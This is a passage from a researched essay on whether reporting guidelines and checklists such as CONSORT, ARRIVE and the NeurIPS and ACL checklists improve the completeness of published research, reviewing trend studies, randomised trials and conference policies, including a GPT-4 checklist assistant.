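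The precaution seems to matter. *The quality of reports of randomised trials in 2000 and 2006* (Hopewell, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) cites an analysis of 146 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. For subjective outcomes, trials with inadequate or unclear concealment had odds ratios averaging 0.69 times those of well-concealed trials. So if well-concealed trials found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, the other trials would have found a cut of about 45% (1 − 0.8 × 0.69). The analysis grouped trials that handled concealment badly with trials that failed to describe it, so it can't show how much each contributed to the exaggeration.

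Hopewell and colleagues also examined 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and listed in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Ten years after the first version of CONSORT, 75% of these reports omitted how the allocation was concealed. They compared the reports with an earlier team's sample of 519 from December 2000, just before the 2001 revision of CONSORT.

| Detail reported | December 2000 | December 2006 |
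|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | 45% | 53% |
| Sample size calculation | 27% | 45% |
| Method of generating the random sequence | 21% | 34% |
| Method of concealing the allocation | 18% | 25% |

These gains are modest, and the two samples are not fully comparable, because different people read them and the share of drug trials fell from 76% to 58%. Reporting also varied widely between journals. Hopewell and colleagues cite a study of five leading medical journals in which 48% of trials from 2002 and 2003 described concealment, and another of Chinese journals in which 0.3% did.

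### Journals that endorsed CONSORT

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarised a review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. They counted a journal as an endorser if it had published an editorial supporting CONSORT, told authors to follow it, or required a completed checklist, so their definition includes some mandates.

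Reporting was better in endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. The measures were the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about blinding and a total score. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment, 1.61 times as likely to explain the sample size and 1.59 times as likely to describe how the investigators generated the random sequence. If 20% of trials in other journals described concealment, for example, a ratio of 1.81 would mean that 36% did in endorsing journals. The fourth significant difference was a higher total score. The fifth, in how well the introduction explained the trial's rationale, was small and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded studies that didn't strictly meet their definition of endorsement.

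They found no benefit for descriptions of the treatments or of who could take part. Authors can hardly write about a trial without mentioning these, so a guideline may have had less to add.

The review also compared the same journals before and after endorsement, which removes fixed differences between journals. Only 11 evaluations did this, and 15 of the 27 measures had fewer than five evaluations. Most of the before-and-after results favoured CONSORT, but reporting was improving anyway.

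None of the evaluations was a randomised trial, and journals that endorse CONSORT may differ from others in ways that affect reporting. *Evolution of poor reporting and inadequate methods over time* (Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues, 2017) used Cochrane reviewers' judgements of 20,920 trials. For 38.0% of the trials in journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) of at least 10, reviewers couldn't tell whether the allocation had been adequately concealed. The share was 73.4% in journals with no impact factor. Prestigious journals can afford statistical reviewers and can reject badly written papers. If they are also more likely to endorse CONSORT, endorsement will look more effective than it is.

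*Completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials* (Wilson, Burnett and colleagues, 2018) adjusted for some of these differences. It scored 177 stroke trials from 1997 to 2016 on ten important items. Trials in endorsing journals reported 6.6 items on average, and the others reported 4.7. After adjustment for year, sample size, funding, the journal's citations and other factors, the gap was still 1.4 items (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.0). This is better evidence for an effect than the unadjusted comparisons, although no adjustment can fully capture how carefully a journal edits its papers.

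But endorsement can't explain why the reporting of stroke trials improved over time. The average score rose from 4.9 in 1997–2000 to 6.8 in 2010–2016, while the share of trials in endorsing journals fell from 73% to 51%, because many new open-access journals had not endorsed CONSORT. Even if endorsement adds 1.4 items, this fall would have lowered the average score by about 0.3. Perhaps authors had learned what to report and did so wherever they published. Two of the ten items were the trial's registration number and access to its protocol, so the spread of registration may also explain part of the rise.

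A stricter policy may also have a larger effect than the review found. Turner and colleagues had too little information to account for whether journals checked compliance, and they describe endorsement as a weak intervention. Blanco and colleagues report that dozens of journals have since begun to require a completed checklist.

### Half a century of trial reports

Several teams have tracked reporting over longer periods, and all found improvement. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check 21,041 open-access trial reports against the 2010 checklist. Reports from before 1990 contained 27% of the items on average. The share rose to 34% in the 1990s, about 45% in the 2000s and 57% from 2010 to 2024.

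Reporting was therefore already improving before CONSORT, and it seems to have improved faster afterwards. This is more encouraging than the results for machine learning conferences, where Coakley and colleagues found no general acceleration. But the 2010 checklist includes items that were rare in earlier decades, such as a registration number, so part of the later gain reflects new practices rather than fuller descriptions of old ones. The model also made mistakes, with human readers judging 81% of its assessments correct and another 10% partly correct.

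Allocation concealment has improved too, but estimates of how often authors report it differ widely.

| Source | Who judged the trials | Earliest period | Latest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilicoglu and colleagues | Software that read the papers | 5% (1966–1990) | 19% (2010–2018) |
| Rademaker and colleagues | Cochrane reviewers | 34% (up to 1995) | 45% (2010–2016) |
| Dechartres and colleagues | Cochrane reviewers | 30% (1986–1990) | 55% (2011–2014) |

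The first row comes from *Methodology reporting improved over time in 176,469 randomized controlled trials* (Kilicoglu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), and the second from *The effect of the CONSORT statement* (Rademaker, Ramakers and colleagues, 2020), which covered 989 trials. The last two rows give the share of trials that reviewers did not rate "unclear". Cochrane reviewers sometimes ask authors for missing information, and they can look it up in trial registries, which the software could not do. Their ratings could therefore improve because information became easier to find elsewhere, even if the papers stayed the same. The reviewers may also leave out the worst trials.

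The timing isn't clear evidence of an effect from CONSORT either. Rademaker and colleagues grouped trials by the dates of CONSORT's successive versions. The share with unclear concealment was 66% up to 1995 and 64% in 2001–2009, then fell to 55% from 2010. For the method of generating the random sequence, the unclear share fell steadily, from 65% to 55%, 44% and 38%. CONSORT covered both details, so something else must have made concealment harder to improve. Perhaps authors can describe the sequence with a phrase like "computer-generated", whereas concealment takes more explanation.

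Despite these gains, most researchers who examine trial reports are disappointed. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) cites two reviews of studies on adherence to reporting guidelines, in which more than 85% of the studies concluded that reporting was inadequate. That figure is a share of studies, not of papers. The researchers who ran the studies set their own standards, and a field can improve for decades and still fall short of them.

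Recent studies of individual specialties had similar findings. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials examining nutritional interventions* (2026) covered 75 trials in people with mild cognitive impairment. Two thirds of the trial reports described how the investigators generated the random sequence, but only one third described allocation concealment. *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine* (2025) found that abstracts in leading dental journals followed about 40% of CONSORT's advice for abstracts in every year from 2015 to 2023.

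### Why CONSORT changed in 2025

In the 2025 statement, Hopewell and colleagues explain that a guideline loses its value unless its developers update it to reflect new evidence, new methods and users' comments. They also wanted to align CONSORT with SPIRIT, the guideline for trial protocols, so that researchers would have consistent guidance from planning to the final paper. They surveyed 317 people, mostly statisticians and other methods specialists, and then agreed on the changes with 30 invited experts.

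The new version has seven additional items and a section on open science. Authors must say where to find the protocol, the statistical analysis plan and the data, and they must report important changes made after the trial began, including outcomes they had not planned to measure. However detailed a paper is, readers need access to the plan to check whether the investigators followed it. Only 1% of the trials from December 2006 gave access to the protocol, and Srinivasan and colleagues found that 2.2% of theirs did.

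Adding items won't by itself improve reporting by authors who ignored the old ones. To make the list easier to use, Hopewell and colleagues added an expanded version that breaks each item into its essential parts. They also strongly recommend that authors submit a completed checklist with the manuscript. The large trend studies can't show whether these changes have helped, because they cover trials only up to 2024 and the statement appeared in April 2025.

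### Better trials or better descriptions?

Most of these studies measured only what authors wrote. Dechartres and colleagues came closest to measuring conduct, because Cochrane reviewers rate a trial's risk of bias as low, high or unclear. The researchers treated "high" as a sign of inadequate methods and "unclear" as a sign of poor reporting. For allocation concealment, the ratings changed as follows:

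| Rating | 1986–1990 | 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 20.1% | 49.0% |
| High risk | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 70.1% | 44.6% |

Among trials with a clear rating, the share at high risk fell from 32.7% to 11.6%. Better reporting alone could have caused part of this drop, so it doesn't show that inadequate concealment became only about a third as common. Some earlier investigators probably concealed the allocation properly without saying so. If later investigators do the same and report it, more properly concealed trials get a clear rating, and the share at high risk falls even though nobody runs a trial differently.

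The fall from 9.8% to 6.4% of all trials is smaller but harder to explain without a change in conduct. Fuller reporting should expose more bad methods, so the high-risk share should have risen if conduct had stayed the same. Suppose that 30% of trials had inadequate concealment in both periods. The share of those trials whose reports revealed the problem would then have fallen from about a third to a fifth, while the share of adequate trials that reported their methods would have risen from 29% to 70%. That could happen if authors learned from CONSORT which admissions to avoid, but some improvement in conduct is the simpler explanation. The ratings can't show how large any improvement was, and when two Cochrane reviews had rated the same trial's allocation concealment, their ratings agreed only 75% of the time.

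Blinding did not improve. The share of trials at high risk of bias because patients or staff knew who was getting which treatment rose from 31.0% to 36.1%. Investigators did not necessarily become careless, because drug trials made up a smaller share of the total in 2006 than in 2000, and patients often can't be blinded to treatments such as surgery or counselling.

A much larger study, *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* (Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues, 2021), used software to estimate each trial's risk of bias. The average estimated risk of bias from inadequate allocation concealment fell from 62.8% in the early 1990s to 50.9% in 2010–2018. But the software put high and unclear risk in one category, so better descriptions of the methods could have produced the fall even if the methods themselves hadn't changed.

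Even if trials did improve, CONSORT may not have been the cause. Vinkers and colleagues suggest that growing knowledge, compulsory registration and stricter journal requirements all contributed. Registration is a strong rival explanation because investigators who register a trial in advance must commit to a plan, which makes later changes easier to detect. The share of papers with a registration number rose from 0.4% in the early 1990s to 46.7% in 2010–2018. Over the same period, the share that mentioned CONSORT rose from 1% to 19.5%, although authors can follow the guideline without naming it.

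Registration can't explain the earliest gains, because reporting had already improved between 2000 and December 2006, when only 9% of the trials gave registration details. It could explain more of the later gains. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sample, the 1,790 trials with a number from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, reported about 65% of the items, compared with 57% for all trials from 2010 to 2024. However, giving the number itself satisfies one item, and teams that register their trials may already be more careful.

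There is less evidence that funders or regulators made the difference. Among these registered trials, those with US federal funding reported 65.1% of the items and those with industry funding 63.6%, though the federal figure comes from about 20 trials. Trials overseen by the US drug regulator reported slightly fewer items than other trials (61.1% compared with 67.4%). Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that reporting to a regulator may compete with reporting in a journal. These comparisons would not show the effect of any rule that applied to nearly all trials, because both groups would have improved together.

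## What did randomised trials of checklists find?

Randomised trials can separate a checklist's effect from that of other changes, such as trial registration, but they are rare. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) cites a review that found 31 ways of getting authors to follow reporting guidelines. Researchers had tested only four of them in randomised trials.

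In most trials of checklists, a journal adds a step for randomly chosen manuscripts, and assessors who don't know which manuscripts were chosen count the checklist items each paper reports. Emailing authors or reviewers made little difference. Having an expert check the manuscript made a large difference, but the main trial of this had only 24 manuscripts.

### Authors asked for a checklist

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest trial, IICARus. It covered 1,689 manuscripts on animal experiments submitted to the journal PLOS ONE between March and June 2015. For half of them, the journal told authors to complete the checklist from ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal research, and to give the page where their manuscript covered each item. For the other half, it kept to its usual practice of encouraging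 authors to follow ARRIVE without asking for a checklist.

The journal told authors by email that their manuscript could not advance without the checklist, but if they ignored a second request, it sent the manuscript on anyway. It did this with 31 of the 332 papers it eventually accepted from the checklist group. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

Trained assessors scored those 332 papers and 340 accepted papers from the control group. The main outcome was the share of papers that complied with all 38 parts of ARRIVE, which was zero in both groups. Even the best papers fell far short, so this outcome could hardly have detected an effect. The median paper complied with 39.5% of the relevant parts in the checklist group and 36.8% in the control group.

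Only one of the 38 parts showed a significant gain after the researchers allowed for testing so many. The share of papers that described how the animals were kept, including their food, water and light cycle, rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. This is a gain of 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 29, calculated from the published counts. Authors can easily add such details to a finished manuscript, just as machine learning authors can add their hardware. Explaining the number of animals is harder for a team that never calculated how many it needed. Only 7.5% of papers in the checklist group explained their number of animals, compared with 3.5% in the control group.

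Hair and colleagues conclude that a checklist without compliance checks has "little or no impact". Their detailed results are also consistent with a small general improvement. Reporting was better in the checklist group for 29 of the 38 parts, worse for six and the same for three, with an average gain of about 2.5 points. But papers that report one part well often report others well too, so the checklist group could have scored higher on many parts because it happened to include slightly better-reported papers.

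The structure of ARRIVE may also have hidden a gain in the reporting of randomisation. In the checklist group, 41.5% of papers said whether the researchers had assigned animals to treatments at random, compared with 29.1% in the control group, a difference with an interval of about 5 to 20 points. But ARRIVE covers randomisation and blinding in a single part, and reporting of blinded assessment hardly differed between the groups (19.2% and 18.8%), so compliance with that part rose only from 8.3% to 10.5%. The gain for randomisation is less certain than the one for animal care because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

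In medicine, authors also have to find the right checklist. In 2018, Blanco and other researchers examined 12 trial teams and found that half had overlooked an extension they needed. In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) tested a website that combined the main CONSORT checklist with the extensions for a particular trial. The 46 journals that took part endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. Their editors directed authors to the site when requesting revisions. The site randomly gave authors either a customised checklist to submit with their revision or only a tool for drawing a diagram of how patients moved through the trial.

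The assessors looked for ten important but often missing CONSORT items, plus five for each extension. Among 197 trial reports, those in the customised checklist group contained 51% of the items on average and those in the control group 47%, a difference of 4 percentage points (interval −2 to 10).

Authors had to describe their own trial to the tool to get the right list, and more than a fifth chose a wrong extension or missed one they needed. The list didn't explain how to satisfy each item. The researchers had planned to count how many authors submitted the completed checklist to the journal, but this proved too difficult, so we don't know how many used it.

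The researchers had to exclude 127 of 324 manuscripts because the journals had enrolled many unsuitable ones, mostly manuscripts that didn't report a randomised trial. But the scores varied only about half as much as the researchers had assumed, which more than made up for the lost manuscripts. The interval extends 6 points either side of the estimate, whereas their original assumptions implied about 9, so the estimate is more precise than planned, although the researchers say it is less precise.

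The WebCONSORT trial was designed to detect a 15-point gain in reporting. Cobo and González (2016), in *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results*, point out that the conclusion of "no important difference" makes sense by that standard. The result makes a 15-point gain very unlikely, but the tool could still have improved reporting by about 5 points.

### Prompts for authors as they write

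A checklist may come too late if authors see it only after they have finished the manuscript. *Impact of an online writing aid tool* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015) tested COBWEB, a tool that shows the relevant CONSORT item above the box where the author is writing. Below the item, the tool lists the details to include and gives an example of good reporting. For a trial of surgery, the details include anaesthesia and care before and after the operation.

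The participants were 41 master's and doctoral students in public health and medical research. In a four-hour session, each student received the protocol of a different real trial and wrote six parts of its methods section. They had the tool for three randomly chosen parts and a blank box for the other three. Assessors gave the parts written with the tool an average of 7.1 out of 10 for completeness and the others 5.0, a difference of 2.1 (interval 1.5 to 2.7).

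This effect is much larger than in IICARus or WebCONSORT, but the conditions were more favourable. The assessors looked for the kinds of details the bullet points requested. Students also got credit for noting that the protocol lacked a detail, whereas the author of a real paper would have to find the missing detail. When the students wrote without the tool, they had no checklist, although 24 of the 41 said they were familiar with reporting guidelines.

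The gain was also very uneven. Scores rose from 2.7 to 8.1 for the description of the trial's design and from 4.6 to 8.4 for randomisation. Together, these two parts account for about two thirds of the total gain. The tool made no clear difference to the parts on blinding (0.7, interval −0.7 to 2.0) and outcomes (−0.3, interval −2.0 to 1.3). Students scored above 6 on both without help, so they had less room to improve.

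Barnes and colleagues also scored the published articles about the same trials, from two leading medical journals. The students' text was about as complete as the published text when they wrote without the tool, and scored 1.7 points higher than it when they used the tool (interval 1.1 to 2.4). The assessors knew which texts came from the journals, and they didn't judge whether the students' versions were readable. Even so, experienced authors apparently leave out details that a student will include when prompted. Researchers would need to test the tool on authors preparing real submissions to see how much of the gain remains.

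### Reminders for reviewers

Speich and colleagues tested whether reviewers who were reminded of key reporting items would get authors to add missing information. In their first trial, CONSORT-PR, seven journals emailed some reviewers a list of ten important but poorly reported CONSORT items, with brief explanations, and asked them to check the manuscript for each item and request anything missing. Reviewers in the control group got only the journal's usual instructions. The second trial, SPIRIT-PR, tested the same approach on trial protocols at one journal, using ten items from the SPIRIT guideline.

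Neither reminder had a detectable effect on reporting. In CONSORT-PR, the 243 published articles contained an average of 69.3% of the ten items with the reminder and 66.6% without it, a difference of 2.7 points (interval −2.6 to 8.0). In SPIRIT-PR, the 178 published protocols contained an average of 46.1% with the reminder and 45.6% without it, a difference of 0.5 points (interval −5.2 to 6.3). The reminders also had no clear effect on how many manuscripts the journals accepted or how quickly they reached a first decision.

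In their plan for CONSORT-PR, *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers*, Speich, Schroter and colleagues (2020) predicted a rise from 56% to 70%. The result effectively rules out a gain of that size. The control articles were more complete than expected, which left less room for improvement, but this can't explain the result for the protocols, which lacked more than half of the items.

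It isn't clear why the reminder didn't work. It came separately from the journal's standard email, so some reviewers may have missed it. Others may have been too busy to act on it, or may have known no more about reporting guidelines than the authors did. Or they may have asked for the missing details and been ignored. Speich and colleagues collected a sample of reviewers' comments to investigate this in a separate study. They also cite a trial by Jones and colleagues in which journals gave reviewers the main outcome that the investigators had registered in advance. This didn't make the outcomes in the published papers more likely to match the registered ones.

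Reviewers can find missing details if they get more help. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, a non-randomised study, early-career researchers took an online training course and then used a tool that broke ten important CONSORT items into yes-or-no questions. They detected poor reporting better than the usual reviewers did. But the study measured only whether they spotted the problems, not whether authors fixed them.

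According to Blanco and colleagues, some editors don't want reviewers to check reporting because they fear the reviewers will then say less about whether the research is new and important. A journal can avoid this problem by giving the task to someone else.

### An expert who checks the manuscript

In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) tested a reporting checklist and an additional statistical reviewer at the Spanish weekly *Medicina Clínica*. All manuscripts went to two clinical reviewers. The researchers randomised whether those reviewers received the checklist, with a letter suggesting that they use it, and whether a statistical expert also reviewed the manuscript. Two evaluators then rated the first and final versions of 115 manuscripts on a scale from 36 to 180, which covers style and interpretation as well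 as reporting.

Adding the statistical reviewer increased the improvement between versions by 5.5 points on this scale, and suggesting the checklist increased it by 0.9. The published intervals, 4.3 to 6.7 and −0.3 to 2.1, are too narrow for the reported variation in scores. They appear to extend one standard error on either side of the estimate instead of about two. Corrected intervals would be roughly 3.2 to 7.8 for the reviewer and −1.4 to 3.2 for the checklist, so the reviewer's benefit is still clear.

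Adding a statistical expert had a modest benefit, equivalent to raising five or six of the 36 items by one step on a five-point scale. The expert was also a third reader, so another clinician might have provided some of the same benefit. The test of the checklist was weak because only three of the 115 papers reported randomised trials and nobody asked the reviewers whether they had used the checklist.

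*Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, by Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, reports a second trial at the same journal, which added a review based on the guidelines themselves. Accounts differ on how large the improvement was. EASE's summary for science editors, *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality* (2011), describes "a moderate improvement in manuscript quality" and adds that authors had difficulty meeting high standards so late in their research. Blanco and colleagues describe the effect as slightly positive but smaller than hypothesised, whereas Speich and colleagues count the trial as evidence of a strong improvement.

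A 2016 meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined this trial with the checklist part of the earlier one. Across 152 manuscripts, the average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval of −0.22 to 0.61. This average is hard to interpret because it combines two very different interventions, a letter that reviewers could ignore and an additional review against the guidelines.

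Blanco and colleagues tested a more focused check at BMJ Open, which requires a completed CONSORT checklist with every trial report. They included 24 manuscripts submitted with a completed checklist and randomly chose 12 for a check by a doctoral student with expertise in CONSORT. The student used the checklist to find where each manuscript covered eight core items, judged whether the information was adequate, and wrote a report with specific requests and examples. One request was to state exactly who was blinded instead of just calling the trial double-blind. The editor sent the report to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

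Revised manuscripts adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items in the group with the expert check and 5.68 in the control group. After adjustment for the completeness of the original manuscripts, the difference was 1.43 items (interval 0.31 to 2.58). Both groups had submitted a checklist, so the trial isolates the effect of verification, a step that IICARus lacked.

The estimate depends partly on how the researchers handled six manuscripts, three in each group, that editors rejected after review. With no revised version to score, the researchers gave each one eight points minus its original score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported paper is a success for the journal. For the 18 manuscripts that authors revised, the difference was 1.75 items (interval 0.80 to 2.75). In the worst case, where the rejected manuscripts in the expert group would not have improved and those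 in the control group would have become perfect, the difference shrinks to 0.03.

That worst case isn't realistic. Six of the nine revised manuscripts in the expert group reached the maximum score, and two others improved. Only three improved in the control group, and none of those reached the maximum. A more serious limitation is that one student did all the checking at one journal, so the trial can't show whether other checkers would do as well. The trial also measured only the eight items the student had asked authors to fix, and the rest of each paper may not have improved.

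### The Nature journals' checklist

In May 2013, the *Nature* journals began to require the life-sciences checklist that NeurIPS later adapted. Authors completed it when they revised their manuscripts. Hair and colleagues say the policy involved substantial work by editors, unlike their own trial.

*Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared articles from before and after the change with articles on similar topics in other journals. The main outcome was whether a paper on animal research covered all four of randomisation, blinding, the choice of sample size and the exclusion of animals. In the *Nature* journals, 0 of 203 papers did so before the change and 31 of 189 did after, or 16.4% (interval 11.6% to 22.6%). In the other journals, 1 of 164 did before and 1 of 189 after.

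Compliance with individual items improved much more, but mostly because authors reported that they had not taken a precaution, which the study counted as full compliance.

| Statement in *Nature* journals' papers on animal research | Before May 2013 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers used blinding | 4% | 23% |
| Researchers did not use blinding | 2% | 40% |
| Researchers calculated the sample size in advance | 2% | 15% |
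| Researchers did not calculate it | 2% | 49% |

These admissions help readers but don't improve the experiments. Even the rise in reported blinding from 4% to 23% may have little to do with better experiments, because authors completed the checklist after doing most of the work. Many had probably used blinding but not thought to mention it before they completed the checklist.

This was not a randomised trial, and the *Nature* journals differ from the others in more than their checklist. Authors who submit to the *Nature* journals have an unusually strong incentive to satisfy the editors. Reporting of most of the four items also seemed to be improving gradually in both groups, although there were too few papers in each three-month period to distinguish a sudden change from a trend. But the other journals improved so little that a general trend can't explain most of the difference. The share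 of papers with some statement about blinding rose from 6% to 63% in the *Nature* journals and from 2% to 5% elsewhere.

The policy didn't improve everything. The same study found no significant change in how many papers provided computer code, though few papers had code to share. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, which compared *Nature* with *Cell*, found no significant change at either journal in how often papers reported the animals' sex.

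### Which effects the trials can rule out

The table below converts the results to percentage points where possible. It leaves out the two trials at *Medicina Clínica*, which measured general quality.

| Trial | Who checked the reporting | Papers | Gain in items reported (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IICARus | Nobody | 672 | About 2.5 points (no interval published) |
| WebCONSORT | Nobody | 197 | 4 points (−2 to 10) |
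| COBWEB | Nobody, but a tool prompted the writer | 41 | 21 points (15 to 27) |
| CONSORT-PR | Reviewers, if they acted on an email | 243 | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| SPIRIT-PR | Reviewers, if they acted on an email | 178 | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Blanco and colleagues | An expert | 24 | 18 points (4 to 32) |

The trials that found no significant effect still limit how large the effect could be. Average gains of more than about 10 points are unlikely for WebCONSORT, 8 for CONSORT-PR and 6 for SPIRIT-PR. In IICARus, the intervals calculated from the published counts exclude a gain of more than 15 points for every part of ARRIVE except animal care. So a request or reminder that nobody follows up is very unlikely to turn a typical incomplete paper into a complete one.

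The trials can't rule out small gains. If WebCONSORT and the two reminders had the same true effect, combining their results would give an estimate of 2.4 points, with an interval of about −1 to 6. On a ten-item checklist, that is about one extra item reported for every four papers. Since the three interventions differ, this average is only a rough guide, but it is close to the average gain in IICARus. An effect this small could still be worth having if the intervention adds almost no burden. In IICARus, though, the median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office rose from six days to nine.

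The trials also provide little evidence about the effect of introducing a guideline to a field that has never had one. The journals in WebCONSORT and CONSORT-PR already endorsed CONSORT, PLOS ONE already encouraged the use of ARRIVE, and the control authors at BMJ Open had already completed a checklist. Each trial therefore measured the effect of an additional step. The observational evidence suggests that endorsement itself improves reporting somewhat, and a trial in which both groups already know the guideline would miss that benefit. But the control papers in IICARus and WebCONSORT contained fewer than half of the items, so reporting clearly still had room to improve among authors familiar with the guideline.

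A permanent checklist requirement could also have a larger effect than a trial measures. Authors in IICARus learned about the checklist only after submitting their manuscripts. If they had known a year earlier, some might have kept better records or planned a blinded assessment. None of the trials could detect such changes, because they followed each manuscript only until publication or revision and measured what it reported, not how well the researchers had done the study.

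Stronger checks plausibly work better, but the evidence is thin. The largest gains come from a study of 24 manuscripts, a study of students in a classroom and a comparison without randomisation. Small trials tend to be published more easily when they find an effect, so their results may be too optimistic. The 2007 trial at *Medicina Clínica* tested a suggested checklist and a more demanding step, review by a statistician, on the same set of manuscripts. The statistical reviewer achieved more than the checklist, but this step added a person as well as a closer check, so the closer check may not explain the whole difference.

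The NeurIPS checklist most resembles the one in IICARus. In both, authors have to submit a form but reviewers don't have to compare it with the paper. NeurIPS is stricter in that a paper without the checklist faces rejection, but this rule would have affected only the 9% of accepted papers in the IICARus checklist group whose authors never returned the form. This evidence suggests that the NeurIPS checklist would produce a small average gain and perhaps a large one for a few details that are easy to add, which is roughly what happened with hardware.

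Adopting the kind of check tested at BMJ Open would take a lot of staff time. The student needed an average of 87 minutes per manuscript to check only eight items. At the time of IICARus, PLOS ONE published about 5,000 papers a year on animal research. Checking each of them once at that speed would take about 7,250 hours a year, or the full-time work of three to four people, not counting rejected manuscripts.

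## Do penalties, public answers or automated checks help?

Few conferences have the staff for expert checks, so organisers have looked for ways to get careful and honest answers that need fewer people. They have threatened to reject papers with bad checklists, published the answers, and tried using a language model to check them. Some researchers want authors to submit evidence of what they ran along with their answers. No randomised trial appears to have tested any of these measures at a machine learning conference.

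### Penalties for bad answers

When ACL Rolling Review introduced its checklist, the stated purpose was only "to inform and educate" (*Arr Changes December*, 2021). The rules have since become much stricter. ACL Rolling Review now warns that "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in the checklist can lead to desk rejection, and its checklist instructions say it will desk-reject papers that systematically fail to give section numbers or justifications. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* tells reviewers to report a bad checklist to the editor handling the paper, not to the ethics reviewers.

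NeurIPS has no specific penalty for a false checklist answer, but its general rules on misconduct probably apply. It treats the checklist as part of the submission, and its *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) defines misrepresentation as a false statement of fact in a submission. Sanctions range from a warning to a permanent ban and a report to the author's employer. The program chairs investigate, the board votes on the sanction, and the author can appeal. This procedure suits cases of invented data, but organisers are unlikely to start it over a careless checklist answer.

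NeurIPS also gives authors some reason to answer Yes when they shouldn't. It tells them that Yes is "generally preferable" to No. In its 2024 checklist, it also warned that reviewers would view a No to the reproducibility question unfavorably if the paper included experiments. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reprints that checklist. Authors therefore risk a slightly worse review if they admit a gap, and will probably face no penalty if they hide it.

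Neither organisation appears to publish how many papers it has rejected because of checklist answers. ACL Rolling Review's statistics page gives only a total for desk rejections, with no breakdown by reason. The careless answers in the EMNLP 2025 checklists don't show whether ACL Rolling Review enforces its rule, because one empty box isn't a systematic failure and the papers with the worst answers may not have been published.

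Conferences do reject many papers when they can easily detect a violation. The NeurIPS position paper track requires that people write most of the text, and its organisers used a detection model to enforce the rule. They announced that they would desk-reject 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and ask for evidence of substantial human work on another 123 (NeurIPS, 2026). ACL Rolling Review has begun using software to look for citations of papers that don't exist. Reiter (2026) explains in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that senior reviewers check the suspect papers by hand, and that the penalty can extend to the same authors' other submissions.

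A senior reviewer can search for a title to confirm that a citation is invented. Confirming that a paper lacks the error bars its authors claim takes more reading, and reviewers don't have the records they would need to confirm that the authors ran an experiment five times. Harsher penalties would do little unless conferences also got better at finding false answers.

### Publishing the answers

ACL published the checklists of its 2023 papers, and EMNLP did the same in 2025. The organisers hoped publicity would make authors "extra careful and thorough" (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Publishing checklists is attractive because it takes no reviewer time, and a careless answer stays attached to the author's name.

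Yet many of the published EMNLP 2025 answers were careless, perhaps partly because of when authors learned that their answers would be made public. The announcement came on June 11, 2025, and was addressed to authors planning to "commit" a paper to EMNLP. Authors commit a paper after receiving its reviews, so many had probably completed the checklist before the announcement.

Authors also have little reason to worry about readers checking their answers. A reader who wants the learning rate will look for it in the paper, and hardly anyone reads the checklist in the appendix to find fault with the authors. Jinnath and Zhao published the first analysis of the EMNLP 2025 checklists about nine months after the conference, and an author who left a box empty was one case among hundreds in it.

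Publicity could even make some answers less honest. A No that only a few reviewers would have seen becomes a permanent public admission, which an author can avoid by improving the paper or by falsely ticking Yes. ACL Rolling Review could investigate this by comparing answers from before and after the announcement, including those for rejected papers, but no such comparison seems to exist.

It is clearer that publishing checklist answers has helped researchers than that it has changed authors' behaviour. Jinnath and Zhao could not have done their study without public answers. *ConfReady* (2025), which presents a program that helps authors complete conference checklists, collected 1,975 ACL checklist responses to study problems in authors' answers and to test language models.

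### The NeurIPS 2024 checklist assistant

Language models could check far more papers than human experts can. For NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg and colleagues built an assistant that called OpenAI's GPT-4 separately for each of the checklist's 15 questions. GPT-4 received the author's answer and justification, the official guidelines for the question, and the text of the paper with its appendices. It wrote comments and gave a score of 1 for no issues, 0.5 for minor ones or 0 for critical ones. The researchers worried that GPT-4 would be too harsh, so they showed authors both 0.5 and 0 as "needs improvement".

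The assistant couldn't process figures or tables or open links to code, and it processed only the first 15,000 words of very long papers. Using the assistant was voluntary, and only authors saw its feedback. Some authors used the assistant more than once, so the 234 submissions covered 184 different papers.

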